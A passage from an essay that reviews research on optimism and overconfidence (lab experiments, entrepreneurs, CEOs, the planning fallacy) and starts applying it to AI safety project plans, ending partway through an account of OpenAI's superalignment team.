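Tenney and colleagues suspected that trying harder might not help much with guessing ages, so they repeated the experiment with ten hard math questions, allowing 90 seconds for each. They later ran a version of the math test in person with Berkeley students. Each cell in the table shows the figure for the group with raised expectations first, then the one for the group with lowered expectations.

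| Test | Score people expected | Actual score | Score observers predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages | 65.8% / 43.9% | 42.7% / 39.4% | 60.7% / 46.5% |
| Math, online | 68.4% / 46.5% | 45.3% / 44.0% | 67.3% / 54.9% |
| Math, in person | 70.4% / 56.9% | 54.4% / 54.0% | 75.6% / 46.7% |

In another math experiment, the people with lowered expectations did best, scoring 45% against 38% for those with raised expectations. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for practice scores, so the people with lowered expectations were probably slightly better at math to begin with.

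Optimism may still have had a small benefit in these experiments. By the usual 95% standard, the true gain could be as high as about 9 points in guessing ages and 7 to 8 points in the online math test. The results rule out the gains that the observers had predicted, which were 14 and 12 points respectively.

In another experiment, nine students predicted the math scores of 99 people from short profiles that listed optimism along with age, practice score and how hard each person had found the test. The students still gave optimism too much weight, so the earlier observers weren't misled just because the experimenters had drawn their attention to it. Tenney and colleagues suspect that people see confidence and success together so often that they credit confidence for results that came from ability. A lab could make the same mistake about its own history. Researchers who were sure that a successful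 method would work may have had good reasons, and their confidence may have added little.

### Persistence and self-efficacy

Tenney and colleagues then tried a task that seemed to reward persistence. They gave 310 people twelve *Where's Waldo?* puzzles, in which the player searches a crowded picture for one man. People could give up on any picture and move to the next. Before they started, the researchers gave everyone the same made-up skill score. They told some people that the score was high and they would probably beat 75% of other players, and told the rest that it was low and they would probably finish in the bottom quarter.

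In a Where's Waldo experiment described in *People are overly optimistic about the benefits of optimism* (Fradera, 2015), the optimistic group searched for 15.0 minutes on average and the pessimistic group for 12.4, a statistically significant difference of about 20%. The optimists found only 5% more Waldos (5.57 against 5.29), which was not a significant difference. Observers had expected them to find 33% more (8.14 against 6.08).

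If the small gain was real, the extra searching was inefficient. The pessimists found one Waldo every 2.4 minutes, while the optimists found about one more for every nine extra minutes they searched. The optimists may have spent the extra time on pictures they were unlikely to solve, but the published averages can't show whether they did.

Short puzzles are a limited test of whether optimism improves performance. The whole Waldo session took about 19 minutes, so its results are weak evidence about a project that lasts two years. Fradera points out that the experiments also did not test optimism as a general approach to life. In a summary for general readers, Tenney, Logg and Moore say they chose these tasks because they expected optimism to help. They also accept that optimism might improve performance more where effort alone decides success.

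Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can do something, an idea the psychologist Albert Bandura made central to the study of motivation. Researchers have linked it to effort and persistence in health, work, school and sport. The findings in this larger literature seem to contradict the results above, but Tenney and colleagues argue that many of the studies don't separate persistence from performance. A semester grade, for instance, reflects both how long a student worked and how well.

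Two earlier experiments helped separate optimism's effect on effort from its effect on performance. In 1984 Locke and colleagues raised self-efficacy before an easy, timed task, where persistence could make little difference, and found no effect on performance. In 1990 Thérèse Bouffard-Bouchard gave 64 undergraduates false feedback about their verbal ability and then had them replace nonsense words in sentences with real ones. Students with higher self-efficacy completed more problems but did not get more of them right.

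More attempts can still be valuable. *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future* (Oettingen and Mayer, 2002) reports on a program that tried to strengthen the self-efficacy of people who had been out of work for more than 18 months. Participants received more job offers than similar people who did not take part. Persistence suits job hunting well because another application takes little effort and one offer is enough.

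### Expecting success and daydreaming about it

Some kinds of positive thinking seem to reduce effort. Oettingen and Mayer distinguish an expectation, which is a judgment of how likely something is, from a positive fantasy, which is a pleasant mental image of it. A student may often picture herself in a good job without expecting to get one. Because a fantasy isn't a judgment of probability, it can't be unrealistically optimistic in the way a forecast can.

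Oettingen and Mayer asked 83 male final-year students in Munich how likely they were to find a suitable job and how often they had positive and negative daydreams about starting work. Two years later they reached 40 of them. Students with higher expectations had received more job offers and earned more. Among students with equal expectations, those with more frequent positive daydreams had sent out fewer applications, received fewer offers and earned less. Oettingen and Mayer found the same contrast between expectations and fantasies among students who had a crush on someone, students preparing for an exam and patients recovering from hip replacements.

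The job study doesn't show that high expectations caused success. Students with better prospects had good reason to expect more offers, and fewer than half of the original group answered the follow-up. The finding about daydreams is harder to explain by ability, but students who disliked applying for jobs might have daydreamed more.

In an experiment reported in *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, Kappes and Oettingen (2011) asked 164 female students to imagine wearing a beautiful pair of high-heeled shoes. After three minutes, some went on to imagine how good they looked and how much everyone admired them, while others questioned whether the shoes were really so wonderful. Systolic blood pressure, which tends to rise when people prepare for effort, fell by an average of 1.7 millimeters of mercury in the first group and hardly changed in the second.

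Kappes and Oettingen call the effect rather small, and blood pressure is only an indirect sign of effort. In their next experiment, students who imagined winning a $200 essay prize reported feeling less energetic than students who had negative fantasies about the contest. The proposed explanation is that people who enjoy imagining a success relax as if they had already achieved it. Oettingen and Mayer expect this to do harm only when the goal is hard to reach. For an easy task, a pleasant fantasy may provide enough encouragement.

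A 1981 experiment by Sherman and colleagues suggests that asking people for a forecast changes how imagining success affects their performance. People who imagined succeeding at a set of anagrams solved fewer of them than people who imagined failing. But when the experimenters also asked people how well they expected to do, those who had imagined success did better. A lab leader who talks about the diseases that AI will cure may encourage daydreams, while one who asks for the probability of meeting the next milestone asks for a forecast. It is unknown whether lab staff would respond as the anagram solvers did.

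### Deciding and carrying out

If optimism mainly helps people persist, it should be more useful after a decision than before it. People need accurate odds to compare their options while they are choosing what to do, which psychologists call the deliberation phase. In the implementation phase, when they carry out the choice, a somewhat inflated estimate of the odds may keep them working, as long as nobody uses that estimate to choose again.

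Most people seem to think that predictions should be optimistic rather than accurate. In *Prescribed Optimism*, Armor, Massey and Sackett (2008) gave 383 people stories about an investment, an academic award, an operation and a dinner party. A third of them rated how optimistic the main character's prediction should be, from −4 (extremely pessimistic) through 0 (accurate) to +4 (extremely optimistic). The average answer was 1.12, and people recommended more optimism when the character was already committed to a course of action or had more control over the result. The other participants rated the predictions that they or the character would actually make, and these averaged 0.82. People apparently think that predictions are already overoptimistic and should be even more optimistic.

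Tenney and colleagues repeated the exercise with percentages and a clearer distinction between the phases. They told 80 people the character's true chance of success, between 65% and 75% depending on the story, and asked what chance the character should believe they had. For a character who needed motivation to work hard, people recommended a belief about 8 percentage points above the truth. For one who had to make important decisions based on the odds, they recommended a belief about 2 points above, which was not significantly different from the truth. The results were similar when participants estimated the true odds themselves.

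These answers show what people believe about optimism, but Armor and colleagues say they don't show whether the advice is wise. The answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Miller et al. (2021), in *Do People Prescribe Optimism, Overoptimism, or Neither?*, used three of the same stories with 663 students. When asked whether a character should be optimistic, students mostly recommended optimism. When asked whether the character should overestimate or underestimate the chance of success, they recommended a slight underestimate on average. In one of the studies, 151 of 208 students recommended, for at least one story, that the character feel optimistic but estimate the chance of success accurately or too low.

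The characters in those stories had little or no control over the result, so an inflated estimate could hardly have helped them succeed. That may be why these students were more cautious than the people who advised a character in need of motivation. But their answers suggest that many people see no conflict between being hopeful and making a realistic estimate.

The two phases overlap in real work. In one of Tenney and colleagues' stories, Jane has just invested in a new business. She needs motivation to make it succeed, but she also has to plan her other finances around the chance that it will fail. If she inflates her estimate of its chances to stay motivated, she may save too little.

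Research projects have the same problem. A team that commits to a two-year project is carrying out a decision, but every few months it must also decide whether to continue. If the people doing the work supply the estimate for each review, the optimism that sustains their effort may also keep the project going after it should have stopped. Gollwitzer and Kinney found that people had larger illusions of control while carrying out a decision, which makes this more likely.

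### Which AI work rewards persistence

If these findings carry over to AI research, optimism seems most useful in long, uncertain projects. Suppose a researcher can try many versions of a method for detecting deception in models, and each version independently has a 5% chance of working. Ten attempts give her a 40% chance of at least one success, and twenty give her 64%. If modestly overestimating her chances keeps her from quitting after ten, the overestimate may do some good, and if she fails, most of the harm falls on her and her employer.

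But failed attempts are also evidence. Suppose she began with a 50% chance that the whole approach was unsound and no version would work. After ten failures, the chance that the approach is sound has fallen to about 37%, and ten more attempts have only a 15% chance of success. An optimist who ignores this will keep working as if the chance were still 40%. Persistence is most valuable to someone who also notices when the odds have changed, and an inflated belief makes the change harder to notice.

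In other lab work, as in guessing ages from photographs, optimism has little effect on the result. Whether a finished model is safe to release depends on the model and its safeguards, not on a reviewer's confidence. A manager's optimism can't make a supplier deliver chips sooner. Participants in the survey experiments by Tenney and colleagues understood this, and thought an optimistic outlook would raise the chance of success by about 3 points for a character with substantial control over the result, and by half a point for one with little.

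Searching for flaws in a model or a security system resembles the Waldo puzzles, except that the players knew Waldo was in every picture, while a tester doesn't know whether there is a flaw to find. A tester who is optimistic about her own skill may search longer, but one who is optimistic about the system may stop early and take the lack of results as proof that it is sound.

Release standards can also create the pass-fail conditions in which confidence reduces effort. If a model only has to stay below a fixed limit on a safety test, a team that is sure it will pass has less reason to improve the safeguards or test them further.

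## What the data on founders and chief executives show

Optimistic people are more likely to start companies, but in the most careful study of how founders fare, optimistic founders earned less than others. Among chief executives of established companies, the overconfident ones obtain more patents, and their companies perform slightly better on average. These data cover years of work and large sums of money, so they are a better guide to business than a 19-minute puzzle session. But researchers can't assign optimism to founders at random, and none of the studies is about AI labs.

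Optimism could make people start companies without making those companies do better. Neither effect would show whether the rest of society gains, since an economy could benefit from founders who mostly lose their own money.

### Who starts a company

More than 500,000 Americans a year start a firm with at least one employee, according to *Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship*, and many stay in business despite low returns. Optimism may partly explain this. A review by the British innovation foundation Nesta, *Optimism and Entrepreneurship*, cites a survey in which 6,000 American entrepreneurs were more likely to be optimistic than people with similar finances and education. Puri and Robinson also found in *Optimism and Economic Choice* that the self-employed were more optimistic than wage earners, and that optimists in general worked harder.

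For *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (1988), Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners. About 64% had started their firms and 30% had bought them. They asked each owner for the odds that their own business would succeed, and then for the odds that "any business like yours" would.

| Stated odds of success | Own business | Any similar business |
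|---|---|---|
| Average | 8.1 in 10 | 5.9 in 10 |
| 5 in 10 or better | 95% of owners | 78% of owners |
| 7 in 10 or better | 81% of owners | 39% of owners |
| 10 in 10 | 33% of owners | 11% of owners |

Earlier studies had found that between 50% and 71% of businesses closed or changed hands within five years. These figures are only roughly comparable with the owners' estimates, because the survey did not define "success" and an owner who sells a business may have done well. The gap between the two columns is harder to justify. If these firms were a fair sample of their kind, their average chance of success could not be both 8.1 and 5.9 in 10. Half the owners had already been in business for a year or more, so some of the weakest similar firms had probably closed by then, which might justify part of the gap.

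Cooper and colleagues then checked whether owners rated their chances higher when they had advantages that earlier research had linked to success. Nine such characteristics, including education, business experience, partners and starting capital, together explained only about 1% of the variation in the odds that owners gave their own firms. Poorly prepared owners were about as hopeful as well-prepared ones, so an outsider could learn almost nothing about a firm from its founder's confidence.

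The survey can't show that optimism made these people go into business, because they answered it after they had started. People tend to describe an option more favorably once they have chosen it. The owners had also committed heavily to their businesses, with the median owner working at least 60 hours a week.

Founders can look overoptimistic even when nobody is biased. Suppose 300 people each have a business idea with a 50% chance of success, but they can only estimate that chance roughly. A hundred estimate 30%, a hundred 50% and a hundred 70%, so the average estimate is right. If only the last group goes ahead, every founder expects a 70% chance of success, but about half fail. Chwolka and Raith argue more broadly against the "myth of the overconfident entrepreneur" and think researchers should pay more attention to the information founders have. The cause makes little difference to an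 investor, though, because the founder's estimate is still 20 points too high.

### Entering a crowded market

Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, avoided the problem of timing by observing people as they made decisions. In each round of their experiment, players chose whether to enter a market with room for a fixed number of winners. The winners shared $50, with larger shares for higher ranks. Every other entrant lost $10, and players who stayed out lost nothing.

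If the market had room for four winners and nine people entered, the five losers would lose $50 in total and the entrants as a group would break even. With ten entrants, the group would lose $10. In some rounds the experimenters ranked the entrants at random, and in others they ranked them by scores on a test of skill or knowledge that the players took later. More people entered when the ranking depended on skill.

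The difference was larger when the experimenters had told volunteers in advance that doing well at trivia would help them earn money. This attracted people who were good at trivia, but they didn't allow enough for the fact that their rivals had signed up for the same reason, a mistake Camerer and Lovallo called reference group neglect. Many players forecast so many entrants that the average one would lose money, and then entered anyway.

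This is overplacement, and it may not apply to every industry. In later market-entry games, too many players entered contests on easy tasks and neglected difficult ones, which fits Moore and Healy's finding that people underrate themselves against others when a task is hard. The earlier experiment may therefore explain excess entry into easy businesses, such as cafés, better than excess entry into hard ones, such as rocketry. Other forms of overconfidence could still matter in hard industries. Vörös's *Effect of the different forms of overconfidence on venture creation* linked overprecision to starting a business, using data from an international survey of entrepreneurs.

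### What optimistic founders earn

The best evidence on what happens after people go into business comes from *Curb Your Enthusiasm* (Dawson, de Meza and colleagues, 2019), which used the same British household panel as de Meza and Dawson's study of well-being. It followed 618 employees who later became self-employed business owners and 7,367 who remained employees. Both studies defined optimists as people whose finances kept turning out worse than they had expected.

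Dawson and colleagues measured optimism only while people were still employees, and left out the last year before they became business owners, so a business that did badly could not make its owner look like an optimist. They also controlled for each person's earnings as an employee.

People who were one standard deviation more optimistic were 1.3 percentage points more likely to become self-employed later, a relative increase of about a fifth. Among the self-employed, those who were one standard deviation more optimistic earned £283 less a month, about 20% of average self-employed earnings. Owners with below-average optimism earned 32% more than those with above-average optimism.

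The size of the loss is uncertain. The 95% range for the £283 estimate runs from almost nothing to about £560. When Dawson and colleagues analyzed employees and business owners together, they estimated a loss of £239, with a range of about £66 to £413.

A selection effect could produce this result. Suppose an employee who earns £2,000 a month is thinking of starting a business. A realist leaves only if the business would bring in more than £2,000. An optimist who overestimates its income by £500 leaves if it would bring in more than £1,500. The optimists who go into business therefore include people who would have earned more in their jobs, and their average income is lower even if they run their businesses as well as the realists do.

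Dawson and colleagues accept that optimism might also affect how well people work once they are in business, for better or worse, but their main explanation is that optimists go into business too readily. If that is right, the harm comes from basing the decision on an inflated estimate, which is consistent with optimism being more useful after a decision than before it.

Among people who stayed employees, the optimists later earned £48 a month more, probably because of a flaw in the measure. A person who makes a sensible forecast and then has a bad year looks like an optimist, and their income tends to recover afterward. The same flaw may also make the estimated loss for optimistic business owners too small.

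Many people go into business for independence and knowingly accept a lower income, but that choice would not explain why founders had been poor forecasters beforehand. Dawson and colleagues also found that financial optimists were more likely to divorce and to smoke heavily. They suggest that their measure of optimism reflects a wider tendency to make rash decisions.

### How their companies perform

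Hmieleski and Baron (2009), in *Entrepreneurs' Optimism and New Venture Performance*, found that ventures whose founders had higher dispositional optimism grew more slowly in revenue and employment. The link was stronger among founders who had started companies before, and in fast-changing industries. Both conditions apply to frontier AI, where several labs have experienced founders and the technology changes within months.

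Hmieleski and Baron's study covered 207 entrepreneurs whose firms were 5.7 years old on average, according to a blog post titled *Optimism*. The study is correlational, but the most obvious form of reverse causation would not explain the negative link between optimism and growth, since fast growth should make founders more optimistic. The study also doesn't show whether pessimistic founders do well. Entrepreneurs generally score high on optimism, so Hmieleski and Baron were mostly comparing optimistic founders with very optimistic ones.

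Other studies have found benefits. *Social networks as mediator in entrepreneurial optimism and new venture performance* reports that among 142 Chinese entrepreneurs, the more optimistic had larger and more varied social networks and better-performing ventures. Network size accounted for the link between optimism and performance. In *Thanks, but No Thanks*, highly optimistic founders also did well, contrary to the earlier results, although they received less outside funding and tended to proceed on their own. Optimistic founders may find it easier to meet customers and recruits, a benefit that tests of math or puzzle-solving would not detect.

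Part of the disagreement may come from mixing different forms of overconfidence. *Overconfidence and entrepreneurship* (Kraft, Guenther and colleagues, 2022) pooled 62 studies, separated overestimation, overplacement and overprecision across three phases of a venture, and found that the effects varied by type.

### Inventors who were told to stop

Persistence looks less attractive when someone has good evidence that a project will fail. In *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit*, Thomas Astebro, Scott Jeffrey and Gordon Adomdza studied independent inventors whom experts had advised to give up, and found that 29% kept spending money and 51% kept spending time. They describe the advice as "highly diagnostic," meaning that it was a good guide to which inventions would fail.

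Optimistic inventors spent 166% more than comparable pessimists after the experts' advice. Overconfidence in their own judgment made no difference. The optimists seem to have continued because they expected things to turn out well, rather than because they thought they were better judges than the experts.

Past spending mattered too. Inventors who had already spent $10,000 typically spent another $10,000. Some may have had more expensive projects, but the pattern also fits a reluctance to write off losses. Adomdza found in *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?* that an illusion of control also kept inventors going, and that those who had put in more time gave the advice less weight.

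Optimists may also learn less from their failures. *Failing to Learn from Failure*, published in 2020, argues that this is true of entrepreneurs and that their optimism holds back their innovation. A founder who expected to succeed can blame a failure on bad luck and try much the same thing again. But founders who own several businesses at once temper their optimism after a failure more than those who own them one at a time, perhaps because they can compare the failed business with the surviving ones.

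A founder also has to remember a bad forecast to learn from it. In a recent experiment on business forecasting, entrepreneurs who had received no help recalled a median past error of zero, although their current forecasts were far too precise. Those who remembered smaller errors were also more overconfident. A founder can honestly report a good record that a list of their old forecasts would contradict.

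### The missing failures

Stories about successful founders usually leave out people who were just as bold and failed. Drawing conclusions only from the founders who succeeded is a mistake called survivorship bias.

| | Bold founders | Cautious founders |
|---|---|---|
| Total invested | $100 million | $100 million |
| Outcomes | 5 end with $15 million, 95 with nothing | 60 end with $1.5 million, 40 with $0.5 million |
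| Total at the end | $75 million | $110 million |
| Average for surviving firms | $15 million | $1.1 million |

The bold founders as a group lost a quarter of their money. A magazine that profiles founders worth more than $10 million will still conclude that boldness pays, because it will find five, all of them bold. A researcher who studies only surviving firms will conclude the same, because those with bold founders are worth about 14 times as much as the other surviving firms.

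Real inventions have a similar spread of outcomes. Astebro (2003), in *The Return to Independent Invention*, examined 1,091 inventions, of which 75 reached the market. About 45 of those lost money, while six earned returns above 1,400%. An investor in the whole collection would have earned an average return of 11.4%, better than a risk-free investment but worse than the long-run return on early-stage venture capital funds.

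Only about 3% of the inventions made money, but anyone who interviewed only the six big winners would hear that inventors should never give up. A venture capitalist can still profit from such odds by backing many companies. *Information signals and bias in investment decisions* (Vazirani, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) explains that most investments in new ventures lose money and a few very large gains have to justify the rest. The typical inventor, however, has only one invention and loses money on it.

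The inventors may have known that their odds were long and gone ahead anyway. Some people like a small chance of a very large prize, as buyers of lottery tickets do, and Astebro lists this taste alongside optimism and a love of risk as possible explanations.

Survivorship can also bias the results, either against optimism or in its favor. Hmieleski and Baron studied firms that were still operating after several years. If optimistic founders keep struggling firms open when others would close them, those slow-growing firms remain in the data and pull down the optimists' average. But if optimism more often bankrupts a firm, the worst cases are missing from the data and the optimists look better than they should.

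### Measuring a chief executive's optimism

Few chief executives will fill out a personality questionnaire for researchers, so Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate inferred the executives' beliefs from their stock options. An option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price. If that price is $100 and the share now trades at $167, a chief executive who exercises the option and sells the share makes $67.

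A chief executive's salary, reputation and much of her wealth already depend on her company, and she usually can't sell her stock options or insure against a fall in their value. A cautious executive would therefore exercise highly profitable options once she could and invest the money elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate count a chief executive as overconfident if she repeatedly keeps such options, because they infer that she expects the share price to keep rising under her leadership.

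A chief executive who holds on to her stock options might have inside information or want to show loyalty to the board, rather than be optimistic. Malmendier and Tate checked for inside information and found that chief executives who held their options did not generally earn more than they would have by exercising them and investing in the stock market. It is harder to rule out that some of them tolerate risk well.

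The method has another weakness when researchers use it to explain performance. A chief executive can hold very profitable options only if the share price has already risen a lot. The company's success may therefore come before the executive is labelled overconfident, and a study that doesn't separate the two in time will make overconfidence look better than it is.

The options measure is closest to what Moore and Healy call overestimation. Overprecision is easier to test directly, with a survey. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022) cites work by Ben-David and colleagues, who asked chief financial officers at large American companies for a range they were 80% sure would contain the next year's stock market return. The actual return fell inside the range only 33% of the time, even though the officers were experienced and the number was central to their profession.

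### Patents, profits and forecasts

In *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (2012), Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh used stock options and press descriptions to identify overconfident chief executives at American companies from 1993 to 2003. They report that companies with overconfident leaders spent more on innovation and obtained more patents, which other inventors cited more often. These companies also got more innovation out of a given research budget.

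The benefit appeared only in innovative industries, which presumably offered more good risky projects. The overconfident leaders' companies also had more volatile share prices. The benefit is still the strongest business evidence in favor of optimistic leaders, and it is more relevant to a frontier lab than data on small British firms. A leader who underrates the chance of failure may approve a worthwhile project that a more cautious one would reject.

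Overconfidence in chief executives is also weakly correlated with better company performance in general. In *CEO overconfidence and firm performance*, Miao, Coombs and colleagues (2023) pooled 50 samples and found a correlation of 0.13 after correcting for measurement error, with a 95% range of 0.09 to 0.17. If overconfidence and performance both followed bell curves, a company whose chief executive was more overconfident than most would have about a 54% chance of performing better than most.

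The correlation varies widely around that average. Miao and colleagues estimate that the true correlation lies between −0.07 and 0.32 in 80% of settings. The correlation was 0.15 in countries with assertive business cultures and 0.05 in less assertive ones. It didn't differ reliably between measures of overconfidence, which is some evidence that the flaw in the options measure doesn't explain the whole result.

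There is very little evidence on technology companies. Miao and colleagues had two samples from high-technology industries, with a correlation of 0.03, and four from low-technology industries, with a correlation of 0.18. Neither correlation was clearly different from zero. These results don't contradict those of Hirshleifer and colleagues, because a company can obtain many patents without making much money from them.

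*Nothing Ventured, Nothing Gained* (2022), a larger meta-analysis of 199 studies, also found that overconfident chief executives were good for performance on average. It attributes the benefit to their willingness to take strategic risks. The link between overconfidence and performance was generally stronger where managers had more freedom to act. Miao and colleagues tested a similar explanation and found that overconfident leaders ran companies that were more willing to innovate, take risks and move before rivals. This willingness accounted for a little under half of the link with performance.

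If risk-taking explains the benefit, the benefit should depend on which risks a leader can take and who can stop them. Agarwal, Edacherian and colleagues (2025), in *Governance beyond borders*, combined 116 results from around the world and found that national conditions significantly affect the link between executives' overconfidence and performance. They examined differences in governance, board effectiveness and shareholder protection.

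The same leaders can be poor forecasters. Miao and colleagues cite separate studies that linked overconfidence to less accurate earnings forecasts and to shareholders' losses after acquisitions. They also describe how Steve Jobs, an exceptional innovator, insisted that the Apple III computer have no fan or air vents so that it would be quiet. The machine overheated until connections between its chips melted.

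A board could therefore have good reason to hire an optimistic chief executive and still get its forecasts from someone else.

### Low odds at SpaceX and Amazon

Some famous founders started with low expectations of success. In *The Scout Mindset* (2021), Julia Galef cites Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos as examples to argue that people can pursue ambitious projects without deceiving themselves about the odds.

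Musk said at the South by Southwest conference in 2018 that he had given both SpaceX and Tesla less than a 10% chance of success at the start, and that he had not let friends invest at first because he didn't want to lose their money. He thought that even if SpaceX failed, it might advance rocket technology enough for another company to continue the work. Bezos has said that he told Amazon's early investors there was a 70% chance they would lose everything, and that he considered a 30% chance of success generous for an internet startup.

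These statements support Galef's account, but both men made them after they had succeeded. A low estimate makes a better story in hindsight, and people misremember their forecasts. Bezos's statement is somewhat more convincing because he describes warning other people before they invested. Musk was also not pessimistic about everything. He had planned for SpaceX to reach orbit years before it first did so in 2008, on its fourth attempt.

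Musk and Bezos are also survivors, so their success can't show that founders with low estimates of their chances do better. Their cases support only the narrower claim that a founder can work for years on something she expects to fail. A high forecast is therefore not necessary for effort, even if it helps some people.

A bet at 30% can make sense when the loss is limited to an amount the bettor can bear. An investor who puts $50,000 into a startup with a 30% chance of success breaks even on average if success returns about $167,000. The investor can accept those odds knowingly, and so can a founder who expects to find another job if the company fails. Anyone who needs an estimate of 80% before starting has probably not worked out what success would be worth, or does not think it is worth much.

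### Who gains and loses when most ventures fail

The 100 bold founders in the earlier example lost $25 million between them. If each of the five successes also gave customers and other companies $10 million of benefits that the founders could not charge for, society would gain $25 million after subtracting the founders' losses. Some optimism would then be good for everyone else, because realistic founders would not have started the companies that produced these benefits.

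Ordinary businesses seldom produce benefits on that scale. Dawson and colleagues point out that most new firms start small, stay small and don't innovate, and they advise caution about policies that encourage people to start businesses. In one economic model fitted to British data, optimism draws people into running businesses when they would be more productive as employees, which raises costs for other firms and lowers total output. Anglin et al. (2016) studied the optimism of American founders as a group from 1993 to 2010 and found that it had a curved relationship with the creation and growth of new ventures, so neither rose steadily with optimism. The case for optimistic founders is strongest in fields where a rare success is worth a great deal to other people, and AI is plausibly one of them.

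The comparison with AI fails because the losses from failure fall on different people. When a startup fails, its owners and investors, who agreed to the risk, bear most of the loss, though employees and suppliers lose something too. Suppose each of the 95 failures in the example also cost outsiders $1 million. Society's $25 million gain would become a $70 million loss, but a magazine profile of the five winners would not reflect the change.

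Venture capital works because investors can't lose more than they invested, so one big success can pay for many failures. A lab has the same protection when it funds 20 speculative research projects, but not when it releases a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the harm could far exceed everything the company has spent.

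## How optimism distorts plans, and how AI safety plans have fared

Studies of students and records of large construction projects clearly show that people tend to expect their own projects to take less time and money than they do. Three prominent plans in AI safety have also fallen short of their authors' hopes, but they are weaker evidence of bias because the authors wanted to motivate people as well as to predict. A target can speed up work even if the team misses it, but missing it does harm when somebody has planned around it.

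### The planning fallacy

Psychologists call this error the planning fallacy: people underestimate the time, cost or difficulty of their own project even when they know that similar projects have overrun. Buehler, Griffin and Ross tested it in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). In one study, 37 students writing honors theses estimated when they would finish. They also gave one date assuming everything went as well as possible and another assuming everything went as poorly as possible.

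| Estimate | Average | Students who finished in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27 days | 11% |
| Best guess | 34 days | 30% |
| Everything goes poorly | 49 days | 49% |

The students took about 56 days on average, a week longer than their worst-case estimate. A manager who asks a team for a pessimistic date may therefore get one that is still too early.

Stated confidence was no more reliable. In a 1995 study by the same researchers, students named dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure to finish an academic project. Only 13% finished by their 50% date, 19% by their 75% date and 45% by their 99% date.

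To find the cause, Buehler and his colleagues had students think aloud while making a prediction. The students mostly described how they would do the work and seldom mentioned earlier projects. When they did remember a late project, they tended to blame the delay on something unusual that would not happen again. They did not underestimate how long other people would take.

In another of the 1994 experiments, some students recalled when they had finished similar assignments and then described how that experience applied to the new one. About 60% of them finished by the date they predicted, compared with about 29% of students who made ordinary predictions. Students who only recalled their past assignments did little better than those who made ordinary predictions.

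Predicting an early finish date could still be useful if it made people work faster. Buehler, Peetz and Griffin tested this in *Finishing on Time* (2010) by leading some participants to predict earlier dates than others did. Those participants started sooner, but they finished sooner only if the task took a single sitting, not if it had several stages that other things could interrupt. Safety research is much more like the tasks with several stages, although the study looked at small errands and assignments rather than jobs.

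### Why a sensible plan can mislead

Kahneman and Lovallo, in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), describe two ways to make a forecast. People who take the inside view think about the details of the project and imagine how it will unfold, while those who take the outside view ignore most of those details and ask how similar projects turned out.

Their example is a team that Kahneman joined in Israel to write a school curriculum on judgment and decision-making. After about a year, each member estimated how long the rest of the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked one of them, an expert on curricula, what had happened to comparable teams. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He also thought the present team was slightly below average. He had known this when he gave his estimate,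 but had not thought to use it. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

The inside view goes wrong partly because a plan with several steps can be unlikely to succeed even when each step looks likely to. Suppose a safety team is building a detector for deception in models. It has to create test models that deceive, catch them, get the same method working on a full-size model, make it efficient enough to run continuously, and pass an outside review. If each step has an 80% chance of succeeding on schedule and the steps are independent, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or 33%. For an 80% chance overall, each step would need a chance of about 96%.

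The expected finish date is also later than planned. Suppose each of the five steps takes four weeks when it goes well and twelve when it does not. The natural plan is 20 weeks, because each step will most likely take four. But the average time for a step is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 12 = 5.6 weeks, so the project takes 28 weeks on average. Steps seldom go much faster than planned, so time saved on one step doesn't make up for delays on another.

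Such a plan can be more likely to succeed than the multiplication suggests, for two reasons. The steps may depend on one another, in which case the chance that all five succeed could be anywhere up to 80%. The team may also have alternatives. If it has five independent methods, each with a 20% chance of working, and needs only one to work, its chance of success is 67%. Readers of a research plan therefore need to know whether it requires every part to work or only one.

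### Reference-class forecasting

The planner Bent Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a set of similar past projects, the reference class, and finds how far each one overran. She then raises the estimate for the new project until the risk of an overrun is acceptable.

Much of the evidence for reference class forecasting, which bases estimates on the results of similar past projects, comes from *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), a study of 258 transport projects by Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl. Nearly nine in ten of the projects cost more than planned. The average overrun was 28%, and for railways it was 45%. The British government adopted the method for transport projects in 2004. A railway planner who wanted no more than a 20% risk of going over budget had to add 57% to the estimate.

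Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared forecasting methods using data from real projects and found that reference-class forecasting predicted both time and cost more accurately than common project-management methods. The method can still underestimate costs. In 2004, consultants used it on a planned tram line in Edinburgh and raised the estimate from £320 million to about £400 million. The city eventually built a shortened version of a different route for £776 million.

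Flyvbjerg thinks many overruns come from deception rather than optimism, because promoters quote low figures to win approval. Selection can also produce overruns without any bias, as it can among founders. A government that funds the cheapest-looking proposals tends to pick those with the most underestimated costs. An AI company that chooses projects by how soon they are expected to produce results would have the same problem with delays.

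Choosing a reference class is much harder for research that nobody has done before. President Kennedy said in 1961 that Americans should land on the Moon within the decade, and they did. In 1971, some supporters of the American "war on cancer" hoped for a cure by 1976. A safety team could compare its work with either project, and its members' hopes may influence which one they choose. AI may also speed up research so much that older projects are a poor guide to newer ones.

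### Four years to align superintelligence

Three famous AI safety plans can't show how biased AI labs are, because people remember plans that made headlines, and plans that finish on time seldom do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) includes one that finished on time. In February 2026 the company said it had "moderate confidence" that by January 2027 it could build an internal system that outdid hundreds of outside testers at finding ways around its safeguards. It finished in October 2026. Measuring a bias would require a full list of such goals, each with the probability the lab gave it at the start. The famous cases are more useful for showing how a target works once a company has announced it.

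In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. Their goal was to solve the core technical problems in four years. They planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, and then run it at large scale to do much of the remaining work. OpenAI promised them 20% of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement.

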